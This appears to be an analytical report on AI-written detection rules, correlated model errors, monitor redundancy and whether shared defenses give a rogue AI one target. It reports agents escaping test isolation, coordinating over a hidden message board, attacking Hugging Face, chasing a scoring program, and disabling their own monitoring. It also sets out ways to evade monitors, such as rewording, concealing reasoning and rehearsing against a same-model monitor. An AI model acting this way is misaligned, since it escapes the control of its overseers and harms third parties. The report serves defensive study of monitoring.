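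All of AutoSigma's rules in that test were valid, but this is a weaker result than GRIDAI's because the researchers mainly checked that a SIEM could use the rules and that the rules reflected the report. They didn't measure how many attacks the rules caught on a working network or how many false alarms the rules raised.

### Whether small teams can afford private rules

Generating a detection rule now takes little computation. RuleAutoPilot used about 24,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) per recording when it ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model that organizations can download and run themselves. It scored 0.524 on a sample of 200 recordings. Claude Code, a general programming assistant, scored 0.623 with the stronger Claude Opus 5 but used about 1.2 million tokens per recording. RuleAutoPilot scored 0.656 with Claude Opus 5 and used about 31,000 tokens per recording.

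A model that runs locally also lets a team use its own traffic and logs without sending them to another company. *Sigma-Hunter* describes a small model trained on public Sigma rules for use on networks with no outside connection. Another language model gave its rules an average score of 8.17 out of 10, compared with 4.61 for the small model before this training and 7.88 for the best general-purpose model in the test. But AutoSigma's share of valid rules fell from 100% to 76% when it used a model of about the same size.

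Most of the remaining work is checking the rules. Sigma-Hunter calls for an analyst to compare each rule with the local logs, run it on past data, adjust it and approve it. A company with one or two analysts could probably maintain a few dozen private rules this way, which would have been difficult when they had to write each rule from scratch. A dentist's office with no analyst still couldn't, but a security company that looks after a hundred such offices could generate and test different rules for each one instead of giving them all the same set.

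### Whether generated rules are all alike

A rule that an organization generates but never publishes isn't really private if an attacker can generate the same one. The attacker may have the same report, language model and public rules to work from.

The design of these systems makes this a serious possibility. AutoSigma uses SigmaHQ's rules as templates and is meant to produce results close to what the community already does. It also runs its models with low randomness, because higher settings made the results less consistent in a test on one report. Consistency improves quality, but it also means two organizations that give AutoSigma the same report will probably get similar rules. Sigma-Hunter also learned from public rules, and the system in *From Texts to Rules* retrieves existing rules to guide its new ones.

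The tests also encourage similarity. RuleAutoPilot's score measures agreement with public rules, so a rule that detects an attack by a different valid sign loses points. Rehman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they excluded attackers who adapt to the system from their study. GRIDAI's real-world test used only attacks that Emerging Threats' rules already matched. These are sensible tests of whether a system can do an expert's job, but they don't show whether its rules would catch someone who has studied the expert's rules.

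Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues measured how similar each system's rules were across different reports, but they did not compare organizations. On their scale, higher numbers mean more similar rules. ChatGPT's rules averaged about 0.60 and went as high as 0.84, even though the reports differed substantially. AutoSigma's averaged between 0.43 and 0.50. A general-purpose model thus tends to write similar rules for different reports, and a more specialized system can reduce this similarity. None of these studies ran the relevant test for a monoculture, which would be to give several organizations' systems the same attack, find an evasion of one set of rules, and count how many of the other sets it also evades.

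Organizations could deliberately make their generated rules differ. GRIDAI already writes several candidate rules for a new attack, tests them, and has the language model pick the most effective. An organization could instead pick at random from those that pass the tests. If two organizations had the same six good candidates, they would choose the same one only a sixth of the time. They would lose a little quality if the candidates weren't equally good, as in the ten-check example.

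Defenders could also give the model different evidence, such as their own company's logs. A rule based on what is unusual in those logs is hard for an outsider to reproduce, whichever model writes it. Without such evidence, several differently worded rules may all have the same gap, in which case choosing among them at random would not help. Using different language models would help only if their rules miss different attacks.

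## How far AI systems share the same weaknesses

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and more accurate models tend to share more of them. Defenders increasingly use AI models to write detection rules, sort alerts and watch other AI systems. Two organizations that use different models may therefore still share many gaps in their defenses, and an organization that adds a second model may gain less than it expects.

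### Why separately built models are alike

Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) therefore expects many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to run on a few similar models, and warns that these agents could share failure modes and security vulnerabilities. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and some are trained on each other's outputs.

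*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how weaknesses can spread through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Products built on such a model inherit its flaws, and the model's developer can't force a fix on them. Attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An attacker who can't get a private copy of a defense may therefore find a similar one good enough.

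Organizations can add to the problem even when each one chooses sensibly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan: a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organization but leave them all worse off than if they had made independent, less precise judgments. For example, if every security team buys the most accurate monitor, they all miss the same attacks.

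### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Matches expected by chance | Matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
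| Helm | 71 | 33.3% | 60% |

Buying from different companies would remove only a small part of this excess. After the researchers accounted for other differences, two models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where a model one standard deviation above average matched other models about 5 points more often.

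Buyers can't always tell that two models are similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who compared the models' answers to catch errors would have seen them disagree on almost none of those questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. In its simplest form, it is:

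κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between unrelated errors and identical ones. The full version of κ also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

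The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise.

Errors in the tests' answer keys could explain part of this, which would be less worrying. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models may both give the right answer and be counted as sharing an error. Such questions would make up a larger share of better models' recorded mistakes, because these models make fewer real ones. Both studies also rely mainly on multiple-choice tests, and neither measured whether models miss the same cyberattacks. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

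### Models that check other models

A monitor that checks another system's actions is likely to approve an error that it would also have made. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from a range of other models, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were often more accurate too. Controlling for accuracy reduced it to between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model above a Llama model from Meta, even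 though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

Evidence also comes from programming, which is closer to security work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes two recent experiments in which different models wrote programs to the same specification. In one, by Nogueira and colleagues, programs from twelve models failed the same tests far more often than independent errors would explain. Letting five programs vote on each answer gave less than half the improvement expected from independent errors. In the other, by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Voting was therefore well worth doing, even though the programs were far from independent.

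Models can fail together even if neither has learned anything from the other, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem expresses this with a formula for an AI that writes code and another that checks it, and the same formula works for two monitors. If monitor A misses a share m₁ of attacks on average and monitor B misses m₂, then:

chance that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Suppose 20% of attacks are hard, and both monitors catch every easy attack but miss half of the hard ones. Each monitor then misses 10% of all attacks. If their misses were unrelated across all attacks, both would miss the same attack 1% of the time. But even if chance alone decides which hard attacks each monitor misses, both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 5% of all attacks and five times the rate for unrelated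 misses.

### Measuring a group of models by the attacks it takes to break it

Developers usually test each model's resistance to attack separately. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this hides how far an attacker can reuse the same attack across models. Suppose ten models can all be broken. An attacker needs ten attacks if each works on only one model, but only two if one breaks six models and the other breaks the remaining four. Testing each model separately gives the same result in both cases.

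Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of different attacks that together break a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. When the chosen share is all ten models in the example, the score is 10/10 = 1 in the first case and 2/10 = 0.2 in the second. A low score means the models share weaknesses, a condition the researchers call a vulnerability monoculture.

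Finding the smallest number exactly would take too long for large groups, so the researchers search for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. This method can overstate the number. With six models, the result could be up to 2.8 times the true number even if every search found the best available attack, and weaker searches could add to the error.

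The researchers first tried the measure on groups of 20 simple programs that recognize handwritten digits. The programs in one group differed only in their random starting points, those in a second also differed in their training, and those in a third differed in their designs as well. Breaking the third group took substantially more attacks than breaking either of the others. The researchers then trained copies of these varied programs on labels from a single "teacher" program, a process called distillation. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of them fell a lot, although each program on its own was about as hard to break as before.

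Distillation is common among language models because it is a cheap way to pass on a stronger model's abilities. To test its effect, the researchers trained groups of language models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and then trained two of the groups further on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They used 100 harmful requests and counted a model as broken if it gave a harmful answer. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in a group.

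| Group | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five companies | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

The eight models shared weaknesses even before distillation, since about two attacks were enough to break half of them. Distillation made both these models and a group of six easier to break. DeepSeek's outputs had the larger effect on the eight, and Claude's on the six.

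In a third group, of ten small models, systemic robustness fell by 15.0% during training on DeepSeek's outputs, while the average model's own robustness fell by 5.3%. The systemic measure also dropped earlier in training. A developer who tested only individual models would have seen a smaller drop and noticed it later.

These results don't show that a shared teacher caused the whole decline. Extra training of any kind can weaken a model's safeguards, and a model that answers a harmful request without any trickery already counts as broken. A lower score may therefore mean that the models became weaker, more alike, or both. Researchers could separate the two effects by training each model in a group on a different teacher and checking whether the score falls as much. The group of six is also unusual because its original models had no safety training. The experiment with handwritten digits gives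 clearer evidence about sharing, but the programs it tested are far simpler than language models.

### Why adding monitors stops helping

Suppose a company uses several AI monitors to score how suspicious an action is, and averages their scores. Each monitor's score is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The variance s² measures how widely these errors spread, and the correlation r measures how alike two monitors' errors are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

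When N monitors' errors are added together, the variance of the total contains N terms of s² and N(N − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of monitors. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Adding monitors shrinks only the second part, (1 − r)/N, so the variance can never fall below rs². The table shows the variance as a percentage of one monitor's variance.

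| Monitors | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 50.5% |

Two monitors with a correlation of 0.1 do as well as ten with a correlation of 0.5. In the last column, a hundred monitors cost ten times as much as ten and perform almost no better.

Measured correlations between AI systems can be high. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested language models on forecasting questions and found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents from different families would be equivalent to about 2.2. At a correlation of 0.40, even an unlimited number of agents would be equivalent to only 1/0.40 = 2.5. Monitors that look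 for attacks may be more strongly or more weakly correlated than these forecasters.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, apply the same formula to defense in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They consider a financial system in which many institutions rely on AI agents, and they divide each monitor's error into a part that all monitors share and a part of its own. Averaging across monitors removes the individual parts but not the shared part. If the monitors all run on one underlying model, that model is a source of shared error, and they call the result a "defensive monoculture."

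Monitors can share a weakness through their data as well as their model. Five monitors that read the same activity log will all fail if someone falsifies the log, even if five different companies built them. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend monitors that observe different things. Their conclusion follows from the mathematics, but they chose their numbers for illustration and didn't measure r for any real group of monitors.

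They also distinguish monitors with a noisy view of an attack from monitors with no view of it. Monitors with correlated errors may still detect an attack if they have enough time. But suppose several monitors count the files an AI programmer deletes, and none checks which files they are. If the AI starts deleting files from the working product instead of a test copy, at the same rate as before, no number of these monitors will detect the change. Adding one monitor that checks the files' location would help more than adding a thousand that count deletions.

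Instead of averaging the monitors' results, a company could raise an alert whenever any one monitor flags an action, so that nine monitors that miss a harmful action can't override one that catches it. But if each of ten monitors raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, and these errors are unrelated, the group will raise false alarms on almost 10% of them. If the ten monitors are identical, the false alarm rate stays at 1%, but the group catches nothing that a single monitor would miss.

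### Checks that work in a different way

A company can make its checks more independent by combining an AI monitor with a check that doesn't use a learned model. Ghanem's examples from software development include a program analyzer, which applies fixed rules to code, and a proof checker, which verifies that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the last. Neither was trained on the same text as the AI that wrote the code, so there is no reason to expect them to miss the same errors.

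These tools find a much narrower range of flaws than a language model can. An analyzer that looks for memory errors won't detect that the photo-gallery program shows the customer list to anyone who asks for it, because the code may be following its specification. A proof that the code meets its specification would also miss this flaw if the specification omits who may see the list. Someone has to decide what the program should do before any tool can check whether the program does that.

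People can provide another kind of independence, since they learn differently than AI models do and have different weaknesses. Ghanem points out that they can easily lose this independence. A reviewer who reads the monitor's verdict first may just adopt it, and people who supervise a system that is usually right tend to stop checking carefully. Asking reviewers to write down their own judgment before they see the AI's would keep the two more separate.

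### Seven ways to align AI and seven ways they can fail

Alignment methods, which aim to make an AI system behave as its developers intend, may also share weaknesses. Many developers plan to combine several imperfect methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) illustrates how much the safety of this approach depends on whether the methods fail independently. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is still 10%, which is ten times the risk of relying on a single method with a 1% chance of failing.

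They compared seven methods:

- **Human feedback:** People rate a model's answers, and training favors the kinds they rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** Another AI does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** Two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** Researchers find and change patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty.
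- **Scientist AI:** A proposed system explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** A person divides hard tasks among AI assistants, then trains a more capable AI on the results.

For each method, they judged whether each of seven conditions could make it fail. The table shows how many methods they marked as vulnerable to each condition, excluding three entries they marked as unclear.

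| Condition | Vulnerable methods |
|---|---|
| The AI generalizes from its alignment training in a dangerous way | 6 of 7 |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4 of 7 |
| The AI starts pretending to be aligned early in training | 4 of 7 |
| Training on one narrow task causes bad behavior in many others | 4 of 7 |
| Checking a task is about as hard as doing it | 4 of 7 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 of 7 |
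| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | 2 of 7 |

Some counts may be slightly too low. Dung and Mai say in their text that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, and that Scientist AI is vulnerable to very advanced capabilities, but their table doesn't mark these as failures.

The cheapest methods share the most weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback is vulnerable to five of those six. A developer who used all three would get almost no more protection than from using one. By contrast, debate and representation engineering share only one clear weakness, dangerous generalization. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

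Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoned judgments rather than experiments. Two methods can also share a vulnerability without always failing together. Dung and Mai define a failure condition as one in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing, so human feedback might still work under a condition in which AI feedback fails. They also left out monitoring, which they consider a promising addition because it works so differently from training.

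### When an adversary makes failures coincide

A low correlation between two monitors' misses can make the pair seem safer than it is, because an attacker can choose which attacks to use. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of ordinary attacks and their misses are independent, so both miss the same attack 1% of the time. An attacker who finds one of the attacks that both miss can reuse it, and both monitors will then fail on every attempt, even though their measured correlation was zero.

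Defenses can fail together even without the shared weakness behind an ordinary common-cause failure, because an attacker can exploit a different weakness in each at the same time. For example, an attacker could overwhelm human analysts with false alarms while wording the real attack so that an AI monitor classifies it as harmless. Analyst fatigue and poor model training are unrelated, and the failures they cause might never coincide in ordinary records.

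Nagaraj and Lee assume in their model that the adversary attacks wherever the monitors detect least, so security depends on the weakest point rather than the average. They also consider an attacker who divides effort between a monitored route and an unmonitored one. With their illustrative numbers, heavy spending on detection raises the unmonitored route's share of the effort from 14% to nearly 100%. Correlations calculated from past attacks may therefore be a poor guide to future ones, because attackers will have changed routes.

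Correlation still matters because it shortens the attacker's search. If five monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, all five miss 1 in 100,000, so an attacker trying versions at random would need about 100,000 attempts on average. Suppose instead that, as in the earlier example, the monitors miss only hard attacks, which are 20% of the total, and each independently misses half of those. All five then miss 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.6%, of attacks, and the average search takes only 160 attempts.

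Even the longer search would be practical for an attacker with private copies of all five monitors, and an attacker who understood the monitors wouldn't have to search at random. Variety therefore protects the system only if the attacker lacks a copy of at least one monitor, or if the monitors together leave no gap to find.

The measure by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reflects this danger better than an average correlation does, because it counts attacks that someone has deliberately searched for. But it counts a model as broken if any of the attacks works on it, whereas an attacker who faces several monitors at once has to get a single action past all of them. In their tests, breaking all six models took an average of 1.73 attacks after both rounds of distillation, so for some requests at most one attack must have been enough. A company could measure how much protection its monitors give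 together by having testers attack the whole set and recording how long they take to find an action that every monitor misses.

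## Whether common defenses would give a rogue AI a single target

Defenses against rogue AI are still only loosely shared. By late 2026, leading developers had made the same broad promises and some companies had adopted the same public rules for AI agents, but there was little sign of a monitor that everyone ran. A rogue AI may have a single target anyway, because it starts inside one developer's systems, where all its copies probably face the same monitor. The similarity of other developers' defenses matters mainly if the AI gets out and tries to spread, or if another company's AI tries the same thing.

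### Shared defenses in late 2026

The broadest agreement came on September 29, 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the four-point plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls, including some that monitor what models can do. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path toward self-regulation. Each company that promises to monitor its models can still choose its own monitor.

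A technical standard could be more specific. In early 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for secure AI agents, with comments due in March and April, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary.

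Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes the nearest equivalent to Sigma, a collection of more than 400 free rules for AI agents. Each rule contains an attack pattern, the kind of text to search (such as a message to the agent or a command it sends to a tool) and test cases. Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents copies new rules every week, and Cisco runs a set of them in production. The rules protect agents from outsiders, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page that an agent will read. They aren't meant for an agent that misbehaves on its own.

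The same is true of the detectors in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, which watch customers' agents for signs of attack, such as a program breaking out of the closed environment it runs in. A breakout would probably look much the same whether an outsider or the agent itself caused it, so these detectors might catch some rogue agents anyway.

OpenAI offers something closer to a shared monitor for rogue AI. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reads the reasoning and actions of agents that customers build on its models. It checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. Some types of connection between the customer's software and OpenAI let the monitor stop the conversation automatically, and others only produce alerts. The monitor doesn't cover one common type at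 all. It runs slightly behind the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it.

OpenAI has used one of its own models to check the coding agents its staff use. The model reviews tens of millions of interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

Emergency plans are harder to see from outside. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* repeats an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have privately rehearsed what to do if a rogue AI disrupts banks, telephone networks or power supplies. That doesn't show that they have a joint plan, though OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

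### What a rogue AI could know about its defenses

The worry about shared defenses is justified only if an attacker can learn the rules, the knowledge helps, it carries over to other targets, and defenders can't adapt in time. A rogue AI can learn the rules in some ways that human attackers can't.

A rogue AI could read the whole Sigma collection of public detection rules in one task, while a person might need weeks. It may not even have to look the rules up, because developers train models on large amounts of public text, which probably includes detection rules and papers about monitoring AI. But it wouldn't learn from training about rules written later or a company's private settings.

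OpenAI has observed agents studying a public description of how a test would score them. In July 2026, OpenAI models meant to stay isolated during cybersecurity tests got onto the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents read the published paper and code for the test they were taking. They concluded that the scoring program would check how they had found an answer as well as whether it was right, and in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the right answer. The extra effort gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how they had found it.

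The agents relied on public information about how a scoring program worked, and it misled them because the local version had private changes. A scoring program is not a monitor, but a developer that adopts a common monitoring standard could benefit from making similar private changes to its own version.

A model could also learn to avoid a monitor without reading about it. Many monitors depend on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may stop writing its harmful plans and still carry them out. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear sign that they had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are difficult to measure. It expects that enough such training would make models harder to monitor.

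An agent might also run on the same model as its monitor. It could then ask itself how suspicious an action looks, which would be a rough way to practice against the monitor in private. This is an inference, and OpenAI's account of July describes nothing like it. The agent also wouldn't know the monitor's instructions or how suspicious an action has to be before the monitor raises an alert.

Ghanem proposes a ratio that developers could use to measure this danger. Suppose a monitor misses 12% of harmful actions by agents that run on its own model, and 6% of comparable actions that testers wrote independently. The ratio is 12/6 = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the monitor misses both kinds of action equally often. The test's reliability depends on its examples, however, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an agent may recognize the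 test and behave well in it.

### Whether the knowledge would help

For some public rules, the answer is probably "very little," because an agent could evade them without having read them. Help Net Security gives the recall of Agent Threat Rules on several collections of test attacks:

| Collection | Recall |
|---|---|
| garak, attacks collected from real use | 98.0% |
| hackaprompt | 66.0% |
| garak, all types of attack | 38.5% |
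| JailbreakBench | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 1.3% |
| PromptBench and PromptInject | 0.0% |

The rules search for fixed patterns in text, so they miss attacks that express the same idea in other words, even though every rule had passed its own tests. An attacker gains most from reading the rules that work best, such as those that caught 98% of the attacks in the first collection, and gains almost nothing where recall is near zero.

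Monitors that read an agent's reasoning are harder to evade by rewording. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors during the tests involved in the July incident, but it later ran them on records of the incident and found them very effective. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That estimate may be too optimistic for the next incident. OpenAI had already used lessons from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting such behavior. The agents had also written openly about what they were doing, and some even noted that it was probably unauthorized. An agent that expected a monitor to read its reasoning might write less. Complicated hacking may be difficult without written plans, in which case the agent would have to choose between hiding its intentions and carrying them out well. How much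 hiding them would impair its hacking is one of the most important unknowns here.

An agent can also disable a monitor instead of evading it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that this could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, so the cases aren't good evidence that the agents were trying to escape. They also don't show that the agents had learned what the monitor looks for, since an agent can switch off a monitor without knowing that. If many companies connected the same monitor to their agents in the same way, one method of disconnecting it might work at all of them, though this is also an inference.

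### How far one discovery could carry

An AI can run as many copies at once. Suppose 1,000 copies each have an independent 0.1% chance a day of finding a way past a monitor. The chance that at least one succeeds on a given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If that copy can tell the others, all 1,000 can use the discovery almost immediately.

OpenAI had intended many of its test agents to work separately, but in July they found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal system. When one agent found a route to the internet, it passed the method on. Agents with different tasks then divided up the work, and some dropped their own tasks to gather access and information for the group.

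Differences between companies didn't stop the agents from breaking into both Hugging Face and a customer's application at another cloud company. Each break-in required different discoveries, which the agents made within days. But they used an unusually large amount of computation, and OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses for its public models. The incident therefore shows that variety alone may not be enough, but it provides little evidence of how much variety slows an agent down when the other defenses are working.

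OpenAI also repaired its systems once without ending the problem. It rebuilt the shared system by July 8, which erased the agents' messages, but that same day agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Speed was only part of the trouble, because the people in charge of the repair were fixing a different problem and didn't know about the message board.

An AI that copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control may need to succeed only once. If so, it hardly matters whether a gap it finds also works against other defenses or whether defenders adapt. A gap in a private, unusual monitor would be as dangerous as the same gap in a shared one. The shared gap does extra harm only if other developers' models can use it too, or if the escaped AI meets the same defense again elsewhere.

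### Why a rogue AI might still be caught

Running more copies makes a rogue AI more likely to make a discovery, but it also makes secrecy much harder because the copies make mistakes. If each of the 1,000 copies in the example has a 1% chance a day of setting off an alert, they will set off about ten alerts a day. They would get through a day without one about once in 23,000 days.

Someone still has to receive the alerts and act on them. A team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the significance of the messages wasn't clear to those leading the response in July. OpenAI has since linked its monitors to automatic alerts. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can do a lot in that time,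 even though it is a quick response for people.

A break-in usually takes many steps, which gives even a poor monitor several chances to catch it. If the monitor detects a random 2% of harmful steps, an agent that needs 100 steps has about an 87% chance of triggering at least one alert (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). This estimate holds only if the misses are random. If the monitor always misses the same kind of step and the agent knows which kind, it can take 100 of those steps without triggering an alert. Secret, randomized checks make it harder for the agent to predict which steps will be missed, just as they do for human intruders.

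The agent also has to get past several different layers. OpenAI's include isolated environments, limits on internet access, monitors, and a separate system that reviews actions before an agent takes them. The instructions and surrounding software of its public products also seem to help. After the incident, OpenAI created a test to measure how often a model tries to break into the systems around it, and found that its normal ChatGPT setup could reduce this more than 100-fold. This layer makes the agent less inclined to attack, so it has no rule to evade. It would presumably do less against a model already determined to escape.

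Unlike a human attacker with a private copy of a security product, an AI agent often can't practice against its monitor. OpenAI's service for customers provides no general way to resume a conversation after the monitor has stopped it, so the agent may have no chance to use what it learned. This protection fails if the agent has saved notes where other agents can read them, as the July agents did. An agent could also practice on a similar open-weight model if it could get enough computing power to run one.

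Copies of an AI don't always cooperate. Some of the July agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join. Others objected to particular tactics, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Agents also got in each other's way by accident. But OpenAI's post doesn't describe any agent warning a person, so their reluctance limited what the group could do but didn't alert anyone to it.

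The best argument for sharing defenses is that defenders can cooperate too. OpenAI told the maker of the shared internal software about one of the flaws that agents had used, which gave the maker a chance to fix it for all its customers. Agent Threat Rules plans to automate part of this process. When someone sees a new attack, a language model would draft a rule, volunteers would review and test it, and every program that uses the collection would get the update. A finished rule could still take up to seven days to reach a program that copies the collection weekly, as Microsoft's toolkit does.

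Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and its staff connected the two events the next day. Each company had part of the evidence, and a direct channel for reporting unexplained intrusions might have helped them combine it sooner.

Finally, several developers run different models. This makes a single discovery less useful, though the mistakes that their models share limit the benefit.

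### Deploying a mixture of models

One developer could also use several different models on purpose. *The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an essay on an AI safety forum, considers a company that can't be sure whether any of its models are scheming, or pretending to share its aims while secretly working against them. The company can run only its most trusted model or a mixture. The essay assumes that if the company runs one model, either every copy schemes or none does. A mixture makes it more likely that at least one model schemes, but also that at least one doesn't.

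Whether a mixture of models is safer depends on what a minority of them can do. A few honest models might expose the others by pointing out hidden flaws in their code or showing what abilities they are concealing. But a few scheming models might be able to copy themselves to outside computers, leak secrets or sabotage research, even if the rest are honest. The essay argues that an honest minority is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than a scheming minority is to cause one, so it recommends a mixture.

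It illustrates this with ten types of model. There is a 20% chance that they all scheme and a 20% chance that none do. In the remaining 60% of cases, each type schemes or not independently, with a probability of 10% for the most trusted type and 20% for each of the other nine. If a share s of the company's AIs are scheming, the chance of catastrophe is:

sᵑ

The exponent η determines how quickly the danger grows as more of the AIs scheme. When η is 5, catastrophe is unlikely unless most of them are scheming, and the best mixture is about 19% of the trusted type, with the rest divided equally among the other types. The table shows how this mixture performs under less favorable assumptions.

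| What causes a catastrophe | Trusted type only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly a large majority of schemers (η = 5) | 26% | 20% |
| Danger grows in proportion to the share of schemers (η = 1) | 26% | 31% |
| A single type that schemes is enough | 26% | 73% |

The last figure is 0.2 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8⁹). The possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, so a company would have to be fairly confident that an honest minority could protect it. Almost all of the 20% that remains in the best case comes from the possibility that every type schemes, which no mixture can help with.

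The July incident casts some doubt on both sides of the argument. Some agents joined in the break-in and others refused. One research model was mainly responsible, so copies of the same model may not all behave alike, although OpenAI doesn't specify which model the refusing agents ran on. But the agents that refused did little to meet the essay's hopes for an honest minority. They may have had no obvious way to report the problem, which a company could easily change.

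A commenter on the essay is more cautious about using a mixture of models for the work itself. Suppose a model has an even chance of being trustworthy, and an untrustworthy one would copy itself out 30% of the time. A company that uses a single model then faces a 15% risk. Splitting the work evenly between a trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one is better only if it brings the risk below 15%. The commenter thinks halving the untrustworthy model's opportunities probably wouldn't reduce the risk much. Having the trustworthy model monitor it might help more, but the commenter isn't sure that would be enough.

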